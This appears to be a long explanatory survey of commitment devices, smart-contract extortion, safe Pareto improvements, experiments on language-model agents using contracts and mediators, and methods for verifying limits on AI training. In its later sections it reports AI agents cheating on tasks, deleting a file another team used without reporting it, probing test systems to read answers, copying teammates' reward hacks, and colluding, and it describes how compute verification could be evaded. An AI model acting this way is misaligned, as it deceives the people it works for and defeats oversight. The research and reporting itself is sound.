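An outcome that is good for the players can be bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues note that when competing shops promise to match each other's prices, each does best by charging the monopoly price. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems deployed to check one another. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation represents collusion, programs that could learn more about each other colluded more. They suggest limiting what the systems can know about each other.

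### A coin and an automatic threat

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) use a small game to show how contracts can help an extortionist. Bob has a coin and can give it to Alice. If he keeps it, Alice can start a nuclear war that destroys them both.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob keeps the coin and Alice does nothing** | 0 | 1 |
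| **Bob hands over the coin** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bob keeps the coin and Alice starts the war** | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |

Without a contract, Bob keeps the coin. Alice can threaten him, but once he has refused she would only hurt herself by carrying out the threat. Suppose she first deploys a contract that automatically starts the war unless she receives the coin. Bob must then lose either the coin or everything, so he hands over the coin and the war never starts.

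In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model such a contract as a cut in a game tree, a diagram in which each decision is a fork and each outcome is a leaf. However complicated the contract is, it affects the other players only through the branches it removes from its owner's future choices. Alice cuts off the branch where she does nothing if Bob keeps the coin. Removing an action from both players can solve the prisoner's dilemma, but here Alice gets Bob's coin by removing one of her own actions.

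If Bob can deploy contracts too, the order matters. If he goes first, he can make it impossible for himself to hand over the coin, and Alice then has nothing to gain from a threat. But if she goes first, her contract can respond to his, for instance by starting the war if he binds himself to keep the coin. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that going first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. On Ethereum, builders decide the order of transactions within a block, so a builder could sell the first place to an extortionist.

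Alice can write a contract for Bob and make hers check that he has deployed exactly that one, so hers doesn't need to analyze what his does. Exact matching is fragile when strangers try to cooperate, but an extortionist can avoid this problem by dictating the text of the victim's contract.

Landis and Schwartzbach call such manoeuvres Stackelberg attacks, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits before its rival. A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts, in any order. The coin game isn't resilient. In earlier work on the fees that users pay to get transactions into a block, Landis and Schwartzbach found that the first user to commit could get a transaction in for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space, and that all the users gained at the miner's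 expense.

### Two escrow contracts

An escrow contract holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two such contracts, and only one is resilient.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first contract for digital goods, such as a file. The seller publishes the file's hash and deposits, say, 10. The buyer also deposits 10, along with the price. The seller then submits a file, which the buyer accepts or disputes. If she disputes it, the contract hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash, and whoever was dishonest loses their deposit. Normally the seller submits the right file and the buyer accepts it, which leaves her 40 better off if the file is worth 40 more to her than its price.

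The seller can attack by first deploying another contract, which submits the right file only if the buyer has bound herself to dispute it. If she refuses, she gets a wrong file, recovers her money and gains nothing. If she complies, she gets the right file but loses her deposit in the false dispute. She still gains 30, so she does best to comply. A deposit above 40 would make complying worse than refusing, but in the original version of the contract the seller can also threaten to submit garbage, and that threat works whatever the deposit.

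The seller receives 60 with or without the attack. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that he will harm the buyer if it costs him nothing. That seems unlikely for an ordinary shopkeeper but plausible for someone who wants to discredit the marketplace. The attack also works only if both sides can deploy contracts and the seller goes first.

The second contract, by Schwartzbach, uses an oracle to settle disputes. The buyer deposits the price and the seller delivers the item outside the blockchain. To dispute delivery, the buyer adds a deposit. The seller can then give up, or match her deposit and call in the oracle. Suppose the deposits are 60 and the oracle is wrong one time in ten. A seller who delivered the item and then forced a false dispute would end up with 60 nine times in ten and lose 60 the other time. On average he would get 48, compared with 60 from an honest sale. The contract's rules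 on deposit size also weaken his threat against the buyer.

The contract that relies on a fallible judge is thus the resilient one, and the judge's mistakes help protect the buyer. A designer who checked only that neither side gains by cheating within the contract would have approved both contracts.

### Why resilience is hard to check

These two contracts are small enough to check by hand, with only four and six possible outcomes. Checking by hand quickly becomes unmanageable in larger games. A player with ten yes-or-no decisions can fix each one as yes, fix it as no, or leave it open, which allows 59,049 different contracts, and a rival's contract can respond differently to each.

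Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient test of resilience for games with two players who can see all earlier moves. With three players and some hidden moves, checking resilience is NP-hard even if only one player can deploy a contract. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether some combination of inputs makes a logic circuit output "true", and every known method for doing that can take exponentially long. With an unlimited number of players, checking resilience is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still. These hardness results concern the worst cases, so many real contracts may be easier to check.

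Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can. A designer therefore needs to check only the case where everyone can deploy a contract. Testing one attacker at a time is not enough, because some games withstand any single contract but fail when two players can commit.

### Fighting back against extortion

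Many contracts use deposits to keep people honest, but deposits also give an extortionist something to threaten. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo describe a scheme in which two players put down deposits, play a game and then each report whether the other followed an agreed plan. A bad report destroys the other player's deposit, so one player could threaten to destroy the other's deposit of 100 unless she pays him 40. But she has no reason to pay, because he could take the 40 and destroy the deposit anyway.

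A second contract makes his threat believable. He locks up 50 of his own money, which he gets back only if he spares her deposit when she pays and destroys it when she refuses. But he can't recover the 50 until she responds, so she can threaten not to respond unless he pays her 45. Hubáček and Yeo show that a victim with at least as much money as the extortionist can always win such an exchange.

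A richer extortionist is more dangerous. His contract leaves public evidence, so a court could order him to repay the victim, but the victim would still pay if the legal fees exceeded his demand. Hubáček and Yeo's scheme is safe if the agreed plan gives both players equal payoffs, they bring no money beyond their deposits, and a court can identify them. These are strong assumptions on a blockchain, where someone can hold money in many anonymous accounts.

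Verifiable forgetting is another possible defence. Sun and colleagues warn that existing commitment devices for AI agents have privacy and integrity weaknesses, and that users or mediators may manipulate them. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose running agents in a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can prove which program it is running, so an agent can commit to deleting what it has learned. An agent that forgets earlier offers can't build a reputation for carrying out threats. A buyer's agent could also inspect secret information and forget it if the buyer decides not to pay. The method requires the chip to keep data private, but attackers have extracted data from such chips by observing their timing and memory use.

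### Safe Pareto improvements

Other researchers accept that threats will happen and try to make them less destructive. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, his business is unharmed.

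This surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from losing the market. It also works only if Alice believes his agent treats the two threats alike, and she may still choose the advertisements unless the agent is slightly less willing to give in to them. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language-model agents on 101 scenarios. The method with the fewest side effects had the model translate a threat to burn money into the original kind of threat, then respond to the translation in a separate conversation.

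Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that leave no player worse off, however they would have played the original game. Safe Pareto improvements address a gap in the folk theorems, which show that many outcomes are possible but not which one the players should choose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. With the payoffs in the table below, a driver who thinks the other will swerve expects to get 5 by daring. If both drivers think this, neither will agree to swerve for a payoff of 3.

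In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the drivers play a token game instead. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, after both have committed to act on the combined result. In their example, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede voluntarily, because swerving always gives that driver more. In the token game, however, the two can agree to use this option and divide the 8.

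| Choices | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | -9 each | -2 each |
| **One dares, the other swerves** | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| **Both swerve** | 3 each | 4 each |

If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether to crash, with a probability of 5 in 12, or both swerve, which gives each of them -2 on average. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so a driver who would have dared in the original game should still dare. Whatever the drivers choose, neither does worse than with the same choices in the original game.

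The drivers need to know each other's payoffs, make payments and bind themselves before they play. They must also treat the two games as equivalent, which is the least certain condition. A perfectly rational player would do so, but a person or an AI agent might dare more often because a loss of 2 looks less frightening than a loss of 9.

Safe Pareto improvements aren't always available. If the players can destroy their own money but not pay each other, no such improvement exists when ordinary play can already lead to two different Pareto-optimal outcomes. Allowing payments makes safe improvements possible in more games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the result of the token game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. The outsider has to trust the players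 not to collude at the outsider's expense.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. Each player adds a renegotiation rule that replaces a bad outcome with one better for both. Two programs that would otherwise carry out their threats against each other could then settle, but only if their owners wrote compatible rules before the dispute began.

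## Language-model agents given contracts and mediators

Program equilibrium and the folk theorems concern players who never make mistakes, but language-model agents, which already trade and negotiate for people, make many. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested whether such agents would cooperate if they could sign binding contracts. One of the two also tested whether they would cooperate if they could hand their decisions to a mediator.

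### Four dilemmas and the ways out

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest leads to a bad result.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Each earns the lower of the two prices, but the cheaper seller also gains $2 and the more expensive one loses $2. If both name $5, each earns $5, but a seller who drops to $4 earns $6. The same incentive to undercut then drives the price down to $2, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game.

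In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand another $4 to a partner whose business quadruples any investment. Without knowing what the investor chose, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each ends up with $10 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does.

The public goods game has three players, who each keep or contribute 1 unit. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. Each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2.

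Six models played these games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. Each was told to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, so that the models would have to reason instead of recalling a textbook answer. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

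Under repetition, the same agents had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the results of the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners every round and saw those partners' recent history. A fuller version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.

The agents wrote the rules for mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed a mediator's plan or a set of payments between players, and all voted on the proposals. An agent could refuse to delegate to the winning mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. Unanimity matters because payments that each player promises unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as earlier theory had shown.

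### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough chance of further rounds. For the simpler reputation system, the result holds only under a weaker definition of equilibrium, in which players may rely on threats they wouldn't want to carry out.

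Suppose a contract for the three-player public goods game lets each contributor collect 0.5 from each of the other players. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each player gets 1.5. A lone free-rider would get 2 without the contract, but with it pays 0.5 to each of the other two and ends up with 1. Under this contract, each player does better by contributing, whatever the others do.

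The agents also have to propose this contract, vote for it and accept it. In the proof, every agent plans to do so and to defect if any other contract wins, so nobody gains by proposing something else. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, as it is for programs that read each other, so we can't predict from the theorem whether real agents will cooperate.

### How much the agents cooperated

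The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation, fuller history** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Reputation, simpler history** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
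| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The models had been instructed to maximise points, and defecting was the right way to do that, so their defection isn't evidence of bad character. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored worst.

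Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game. With three players, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the other contributor, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone. In the trust game, repetition worked best, partly because good contracts were harder to write. Most models' contracts made cooperation stable in that game only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

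Reputation worked badly, and worse with the fuller history, even though the theorem's proof relies on that history to distinguish defectors from players who were punishing a defector. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history at all. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because the two weakest models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". The stronger models could make up for poor proposals, since one well-designed contract or mediator was often enough for the whole group.

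Side payments can also leave a signatory worse off, and enforcement makes those bad deals binding too. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have scored if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

### Selecting for the best scorers

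People who use AI agents will probably switch to the ones that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that scored above average. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as selection drove out the more cooperative agents. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it reached 1.00 after rounding. They didn't run this test for reputation, because constantly changing partners make the models' scores hard to compare.

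This is encouraging, because competition usually threatens cooperation. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. Competition in a real market would also lead developers to train new models, perhaps to find weaknesses in a mediator's plan.

Agents could still defect under every mechanism. Contracts only deter defection, and an agent that turns down a mediator can defect as before. Both mechanisms work because the experimenters' software always collects the contract payment and follows the mediator's plan. Outside the laboratory, a court, a blockchain or a trusted company would have to fill this role.

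### Contracts in code and in plain language

Each of those contracts covered a single simultaneous choice. In many real agreements, one side has to act first and trust the other to do its part later. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built CT-Bench, a board game based on this problem.

Two agents cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, so the most direct route earns 70, while an agent that doesn't reach the goal gets nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards both agents can finish alone, on another 20 neither can, and on the remaining 40 only the agent with red chips can.

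Agents can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes. An agent that no longer needs help has a reason to refuse, because every chip it keeps is worth 5 points. Before play starts, the agents have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **A code contract** lists the squares each agent will pay for. When the partner steps on one, the program moves the chip automatically.
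- **A natural-language contract** is the negotiation itself. Another language model, acting as judge, reads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- **A points contract** commits an agent that reaches the goal to give its partner up to 20 points. The agents can still break their promises about chips.

Both agents finished in 60 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with code contracts, 62 per cent with points contracts and 57 per cent with natural-language contracts.

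The judge doesn't seem to have caused the problems with natural-language contracts. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, though checking approved moves can't show how many it wrongly refused. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, the two kinds of chip contract covered about the same number of squares, 2.6 per game. That was usually too few, since the agents needed four between them. Agents with code contracts made further deals to cover the rest. Those with natural-language contracts made about half as many, and when they declined to trade, they nearly always cited the existing contract as the reason.

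The six models, each playing a copy of itself, differed greatly in how often they kept their word:

| | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| **Llama Maverick** | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| **Qwen-3-235B** | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| **Llama Scout** | 53% | 71% | 69% |
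| **Qwen-3-30B** | 94% | 26% | 68% |

Code contracts helped most where agents failed without them. They did little for Haiku, which kept nearly all its promises anyway, or for the two Llama models, which tended to accept trades that did not benefit them despite being instructed to be selfish.

The contracts mattered most when a model that broke its promises was paired with a more reliable one. Wyse and colleagues paired Qwen-3-30B with GPT-4.1 on the boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Under a points contract, which only changed the incentives, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.9. Under a code contract, which removed Qwen's choice about whether to keep its promises, GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5 and Qwen 65.2. Preventing breaches worked far better than discouraging them, and Qwen gained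 too. However, this result comes from one pairing on 20 boards, and a points contract with more points at stake might have deterred more breaches.

In another version of the game, agents swapped chips immediately, much as in an atomic swap. When both needed help, they reached 93 per cent of the best possible joint score without a contract. Contracts are most useful when there is a delay between one side's performance and the other's.

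Deals benefited both sides less often when one agent was stronger. On boards where only the red player could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6 per cent of these games. A competent selfish agent in the stronger position would have rejected many of these contracts or demanded more.

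### Changing the game or changing the agent

Developers can also try to build agents that behave well without a contract, but the results so far vary widely. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

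These tests measure how a model treats the person who set the task, so they don't show how it would treat a rival in a prisoner's dilemma. They do suggest that developers have much control over how their agents behave. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers attribute the cheating to training and alignment techniques.

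People can't list every harmful act in a contract beforehand, so it is useful for an agent to behave well even where nobody thought to write a rule. For example, Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

But an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. The other party to an agreement may also be unable to check which model it is dealing with. Tewolde and colleagues raise the related objection that prompting or training agents to be cooperative relies on users and developers who want them to be.

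Instructions only partly prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

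An agent's conduct can also depend on how the agents around it behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A low cheating rate in single-agent tests may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a group, and publishing violations to shame the violators could teach other agents how to commit them.

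Changing the game looks like the safer choice when the parties can specify in advance what each must do and a machine can carry it out. It protected GPT-4.1 from a partner that broke nearly every promise, which making GPT-4.1 more honest could not have done. The agents' quality still matters because they have to recognise a good contract, and in CT-Bench they often agreed to contracts that didn't cover enough squares.

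### Attacks, stakes and outsiders

In both sets of experiments, the agents could choose moves and write proposals, but they couldn't tamper with the software that enforced them, bribe the mediator, or alter the record of payments. An agent could in principle have written something into a negotiation to mislead the natural-language judge, but Wyse and colleagues didn't test agents built to do this. Agents also couldn't bind themselves to threats, as an extortionist can with a smart contract. Kouremetis caught models reading answers from the test's own files, which suggests that some agents would attack an enforcement system if they could reach it.

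The agents also played only for points. A company with millions of dollars at stake could spend heavily on finding a loophole and train an agent to look for one. It could also use a better negotiator, since developers have replaced the models used in both experiments with stronger ones.

The games also included no third parties whom an agreement could harm. Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion, and in their traveller's dilemma full cooperation means that two competing sellers both charge $5 instead of $2, which would hurt any customers.

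## Verifying a limit on AI training

The software that enforced the agents' contracts had access to every move in the game. Two governments that agree to limit AI training have no such access, because training happens on chips in private buildings, and the owners can lie about what the chips are doing. Verifiable computation refers to methods that let an outsider check what a computer did without trusting its owner. Researchers have plausible designs for checking chips that inspectors know about, but undeclared chips are a harder problem.

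### A cap of 10²⁴ operations

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty to limit AI training. MIRI wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap is lower than what leading developers were already using in 2025.

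Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to measure, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough computing power to build the most advanced models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the cap with a small unmonitored cluster would take a long time.

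Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, which 16 H100s could perform in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that any limit based only on training computation will need continuous adjustment.

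The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the consent of both the United States and China. The draft is mainly a verification agreement, which lets members detect breaches but not block them, although inspectors could have chips switched off if there was no way to check them.

### Re-running samples of the work

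Inspectors can check a declared chip by repeating some of its work. The developer keeps a log that divides the work into short segments. In a training run, a segment starts with a saved copy of the model, lists the code and data that the chips used next, and ends with another saved copy. The developer commits to the segments by giving the inspectors a hash of each one, but keeps the segments themselves. The inspectors then choose some segments at random and re-run them to see whether the first saved copy leads to the second.

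If 1 per cent of the segments are false, each random check misses them with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Almost 100% | 29 |
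| **1%** | 95% | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 26% | About 3,000 |
| **0.01%** | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of segments that need re-running hardly depends on the length of the log. If the log has a million segments, re-running 300 of them repeats only 0.03 per cent of the work.

But a whole forbidden run can take up only a small share of a large cluster's work. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and a run of 10²⁴ operations is about 0.03 per cent of that. If the run were disguised in the log as something else, inspectors making 300 checks over the year would have only a 9 per cent chance of catching it. They would need about 9,400 checks for a 95 per cent chance, which still looks feasible.

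A segment of training may not repeat exactly when inspectors rerun it, even if the developer reported it honestly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors can accept small differences, which a cheat could exploit, or require software that always does the calculations in the same order. Developers have reported slowdowns of 5 per cent or less from making models run repeatably, though the slowdown may be greater for large commercial services.

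The inspectors also have to know where each run started. A developer could split a forbidden run into about a hundred runs of just under 10²² operations, each continuing from the model that the previous one produced. Every run would be below the threshold for approval, and every segment would pass the check. Inspectors can catch this only if they link the runs and add up their operations.

Rivals also have to agree on a machine to do the re-running. One supplied by the inspectors might copy the developer's trade secrets, while one supplied by the developer might approve false segments. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running the samples on machines cut off from outside networks. Small, simple devices, each secured by one side, would compare the results and control what information leaves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*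 describes the same approach, in which repeated calculations and cross-checks remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. The only parts both must trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect.

### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation avoids the re-running by having the chip produce a signed record of what it is running or has run. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, which hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved program. This takes almost no computation, and some AI chips already have such features for cybersecurity.

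In return, the inspector has to trust the chip's designer, the factory that made it and the secrecy of the key, which would be hard for a Chinese inspector checking American chips. The owner also has the chip in its own building for years and may have a government's resources for attacking it. Researchers and attackers have compromised attestation hardware before. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they warn of severe security problems and say insecure chips may need replacing.

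Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass today's remote monitoring. They would start with on-site inspectors and later move to monitoring through the chips. They cite an estimate that developing features that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years, and they had seen little progress by 2025.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The zero-knowledge proofs that let a seller hide her auction rules could also let a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its model or data. Verifiers would then rely on mathematics instead of having to trust the chip.

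Random checks make this possible. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer states that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. An inspector can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 300 million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first commits to the numbers cryptographically, then proves that the hidden numbers pass random tests of this general kind.

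Checking such a proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a great deal, because the developer has to commit to the intermediate results and prove that each step follows from the last. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), when the pass itself normally takes less than a second. Proofs of training were less advanced. Kaizen, another 2024 system, needed 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. In 2026 specialists still estimated that proving a language model's computation took several orders of magnitude more work than the computation alone, though they expected improvements.

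Sampling also reduces the computation needed for proofs. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, proving 300 segments out of a million adds 30 per cent to the computation for the run. At 10,000 times, the proofs take three times as much computation as the run. MIRI's design therefore plans to use re-running first, and zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they mature".

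The inspector has to trust the mathematics and the proof software but not the developer's hardware, which makes these proofs attractive to rivals. However, the proofs can't show that the chips did nothing else.

### Work missing from the log

A developer can also keep a log in which every entry is true but the forbidden run is missing. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish three tasks: checking declared work, making sure that known data centres do no undeclared work, and making sure that no data centres are hidden.

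Inspectors can look for undeclared work in a known data centre by comparing the log with physical measurements. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and its power use suggests that all of them are busy, but the log accounts for only 90 per cent of the work. The missing 10 per cent equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Even measurements accurate to 1 per cent could miss the work of 100 chips, which could complete the same run in about four months.

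Network taps, which record the data passing between chips, give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what goes in and out of a known cluster so that its operator can prove it ran no undeclared work. This gives inspectors evidence of what the chips did, but they still have to judge whether that work was allowed.

In an early scheme, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips' built-in software occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to show which training run had produced each fingerprint, and inspectors would check a sample of chips. Governments would also track new chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough of them for a large run. Later designs kept the commitments and random checks, but many moved the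 recording to devices outside the chip, which are easier to inspect and to add to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with human sources in six layers:

| Layer | How it would reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip security features** | The chip records and signs what it runs | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved security problems |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
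| **Power and other sensors** | Declared work doesn't add up to the chips' total activity | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Staff contradict each other or the records | Some people can lie without being caught |
| **National intelligence** | Spies and intercepted messages expose a project | Hard for other countries to check |

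Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. If six fully independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real chance of missing a breach would probably be higher. The human layers need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

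The layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ operations is much smaller. Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty's cap would therefore have to detect smaller runs than this system was designed to detect.

### How ready the methods are

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That seems plausible for a run that occupies most of a large data centre for months, but less so for one that uses a tenth of the chips for 12 days.

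The technical methods are still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes building a pilot system for re-running work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American, Chinese and other authors, calls for more research and testing of methods that both countries could accept. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 summary by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, though better verification would let them reopen.

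Some researchers would therefore begin with a simpler rule that allows chips to run approved models but not to train new ones. Inspectors would know in advance which models and programs to expect. Training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could limit a cluster's use for training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on this approach alone. A cap on training is harder to check, but it lets some training continue.

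### Chips that nobody declared

Verifying declared chips is of little use if a developer can train on undeclared ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that developers can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

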